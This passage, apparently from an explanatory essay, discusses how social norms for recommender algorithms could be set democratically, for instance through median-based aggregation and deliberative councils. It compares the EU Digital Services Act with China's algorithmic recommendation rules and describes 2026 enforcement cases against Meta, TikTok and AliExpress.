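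For numerical thresholds, the paper suggests rules based on the median, which limit the influence of extreme answers. The five residents in the earlier example wanted night-time penalties of 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.4 and 0.8 for cars. The average is 0.3 and the median is 0.1. If the resident beside the road exaggerated and asked for 1.8 instead of 0.8, the average would rise to 0.5 but the median would stay at 0.1.

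But the median also doesn't reflect how badly that person is affected. With a penalty of 0.1, the planner in the example would recommend the car. If the two residents who asked for the highest penalties each had two votes because they live closest to the road, the median would be 0.4 and the planner would recommend the bicycle. If 300 drivers who wanted no penalty also voted, the median would be zero.

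The outcome therefore depends on who may vote and how much each vote counts. The paper argues that people should settle these questions democratically too, for instance through a deliberative council with expert advisers. Somebody then has to appoint the council, and in practice that authority has to trace back to an institution people already accept, such as an elected city government. The paper leaves open how to identify the stakeholders and acknowledges that a democratic process does not guarantee a good result.

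These procedures could complement one another. A city might develop several versions of its planner with residents and drivers, put them to a vote, and publish the reasons for the winning version.

### Two legal models

Laws already set some limits on these decisions. The European Union adopted its Digital Services Act in 2022, and China's rules on algorithmic recommendation took effect the same year. The comparison below uses the Council of the EU's text of the act and DigiChina's translation of the Chinese rules, *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions* (2022).

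| | European Union | China |
|---|---|---|
| What platforms must disclose | The main ranking criteria and the reasons for their relative importance | The basic principles, purposes and main mechanisms |
| What users can switch off | Profiling, on very large platforms | Personal targeting or algorithmic recommendation |
| Social goals | Very large platforms must assess and reduce listed risks | Providers must promote "mainstream value orientations" |
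| Outside checks | Yearly independent audits of very large platforms | Registration and security assessment of services that can influence public opinion |

A very large platform is one with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population.

Both laws give users some control. China's rules also require providers to let people choose or delete the tags that describe their interests. But a recommender can still apply a social norm when personalisation is off. A newspaper could offer every reader the same politically balanced list without using a profile. In China, the duty to display information that fits mainstream values covers front pages, popular search terms and pop-up windows, which people may see without personal targeting.

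The main difference is who defines the social goals. The European act lists interests that platforms must protect, including fundamental rights, civic discourse, public health, minors and people's mental well-being. Each platform assesses the risks its recommender creates and chooses how to reduce them. Even in a public emergency, when the European Commission (the EU's executive) can demand action, the platform chooses the specific measures.

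In *Governing platforms through corporate risk management*, Griffin (2025) describes the protected values as vaguely defined and contestable. They can also conflict. For example, hiding hostile political posts may improve civic discourse but restrict free expression, and both are protected values. The act requires platforms to pay particular attention to fundamental rights but doesn't specify how to weigh them against each other. A company's risk managers therefore decide much about which norms its recommender serves, subject to audits and the Commission's supervision.

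The act gives some protection against the abuses that worry critics of paternalism. Platforms may not design interfaces that deceive or manipulate users. They must also give people reasons when they demote a post because it is illegal or breaks their terms. That duty may not apply when a platform demotes a post only because a classifier rates it as lacking compassion, so the author might never learn why few people saw it.

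China's rules require providers to spread "positive energy", and the first article lists socialist core values among the aims. These terms are at least as vague as the European ones, but the state interprets them. Providers may not manipulate popular search terms or use algorithms to influence public opinion, and they must promote mainstream values in those same search terms. Together, these rules prevent companies from pursuing their own agenda and require them to pursue the government's.

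Some of the Chinese provisions would have support almost anywhere. For example, providers may not build models that lead users into addiction or excessive spending, and they must protect delivery workers' pay and rest. Under the criteria above, the lack of a way for affected people to reject a norm is a bigger problem than the content of each norm. Users can complain about a service, but the rules give them no part in defining the mainstream values.

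### Enforcing the rules

In China, the authorities can warn a provider and order it to correct its system. If the provider refuses or the case is serious, they can suspend updates and fine it 10,000 to 100,000 yuan. These penalties cover breaches such as addictive models and missing opt-outs. For breaches of the duty to promote mainstream values, the rules refer to other laws and regulations.

European fines can be far larger, up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover. Chávarri (2026), in *La Comisión Europea multa con 550 millones a AliExpress*, reports that the European Commission fined AliExpress 550 million euros in July 2026, but the fine concerned the sale of unsafe or illegal products, not the ranking of lawful ones.

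Two other cases from 2026 do concern recommendation. MediaPost's *EU Commission* (2026) reports that in July the Commission found that Instagram and Facebook violated the act through addictive design, including endless scrolling and personalised recommendations. In November it reached a preliminary finding against TikTok's "For You" feed. According to Bot Mutiny's *TikTok For You Feed Breaches DSA, EU Finds* (2026), the Commission objected that when someone repeatedly watches videos about weight loss or body image, the algorithm treats this as a sign of interest and recommends more. The Commission concluded that TikTok had neither properly assessed nor sufficiently reduced the risk that such "rabbit holes" harm users' mental health. TikTok disputes the findings.

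*Beyond Algorethics* (Machidon, 2025) criticised existing regulation for focusing on transparency and risk assessment without requiring structural changes to engagement-driven design. The 2026 cases suggest that the Commission now interprets the duty to reduce risks more strictly. If the Commission confirms the finding against TikTok, someone will still have to decide how many weight-loss videos in a row are too many, and for which users, and the act leaves the first attempt to TikTok.
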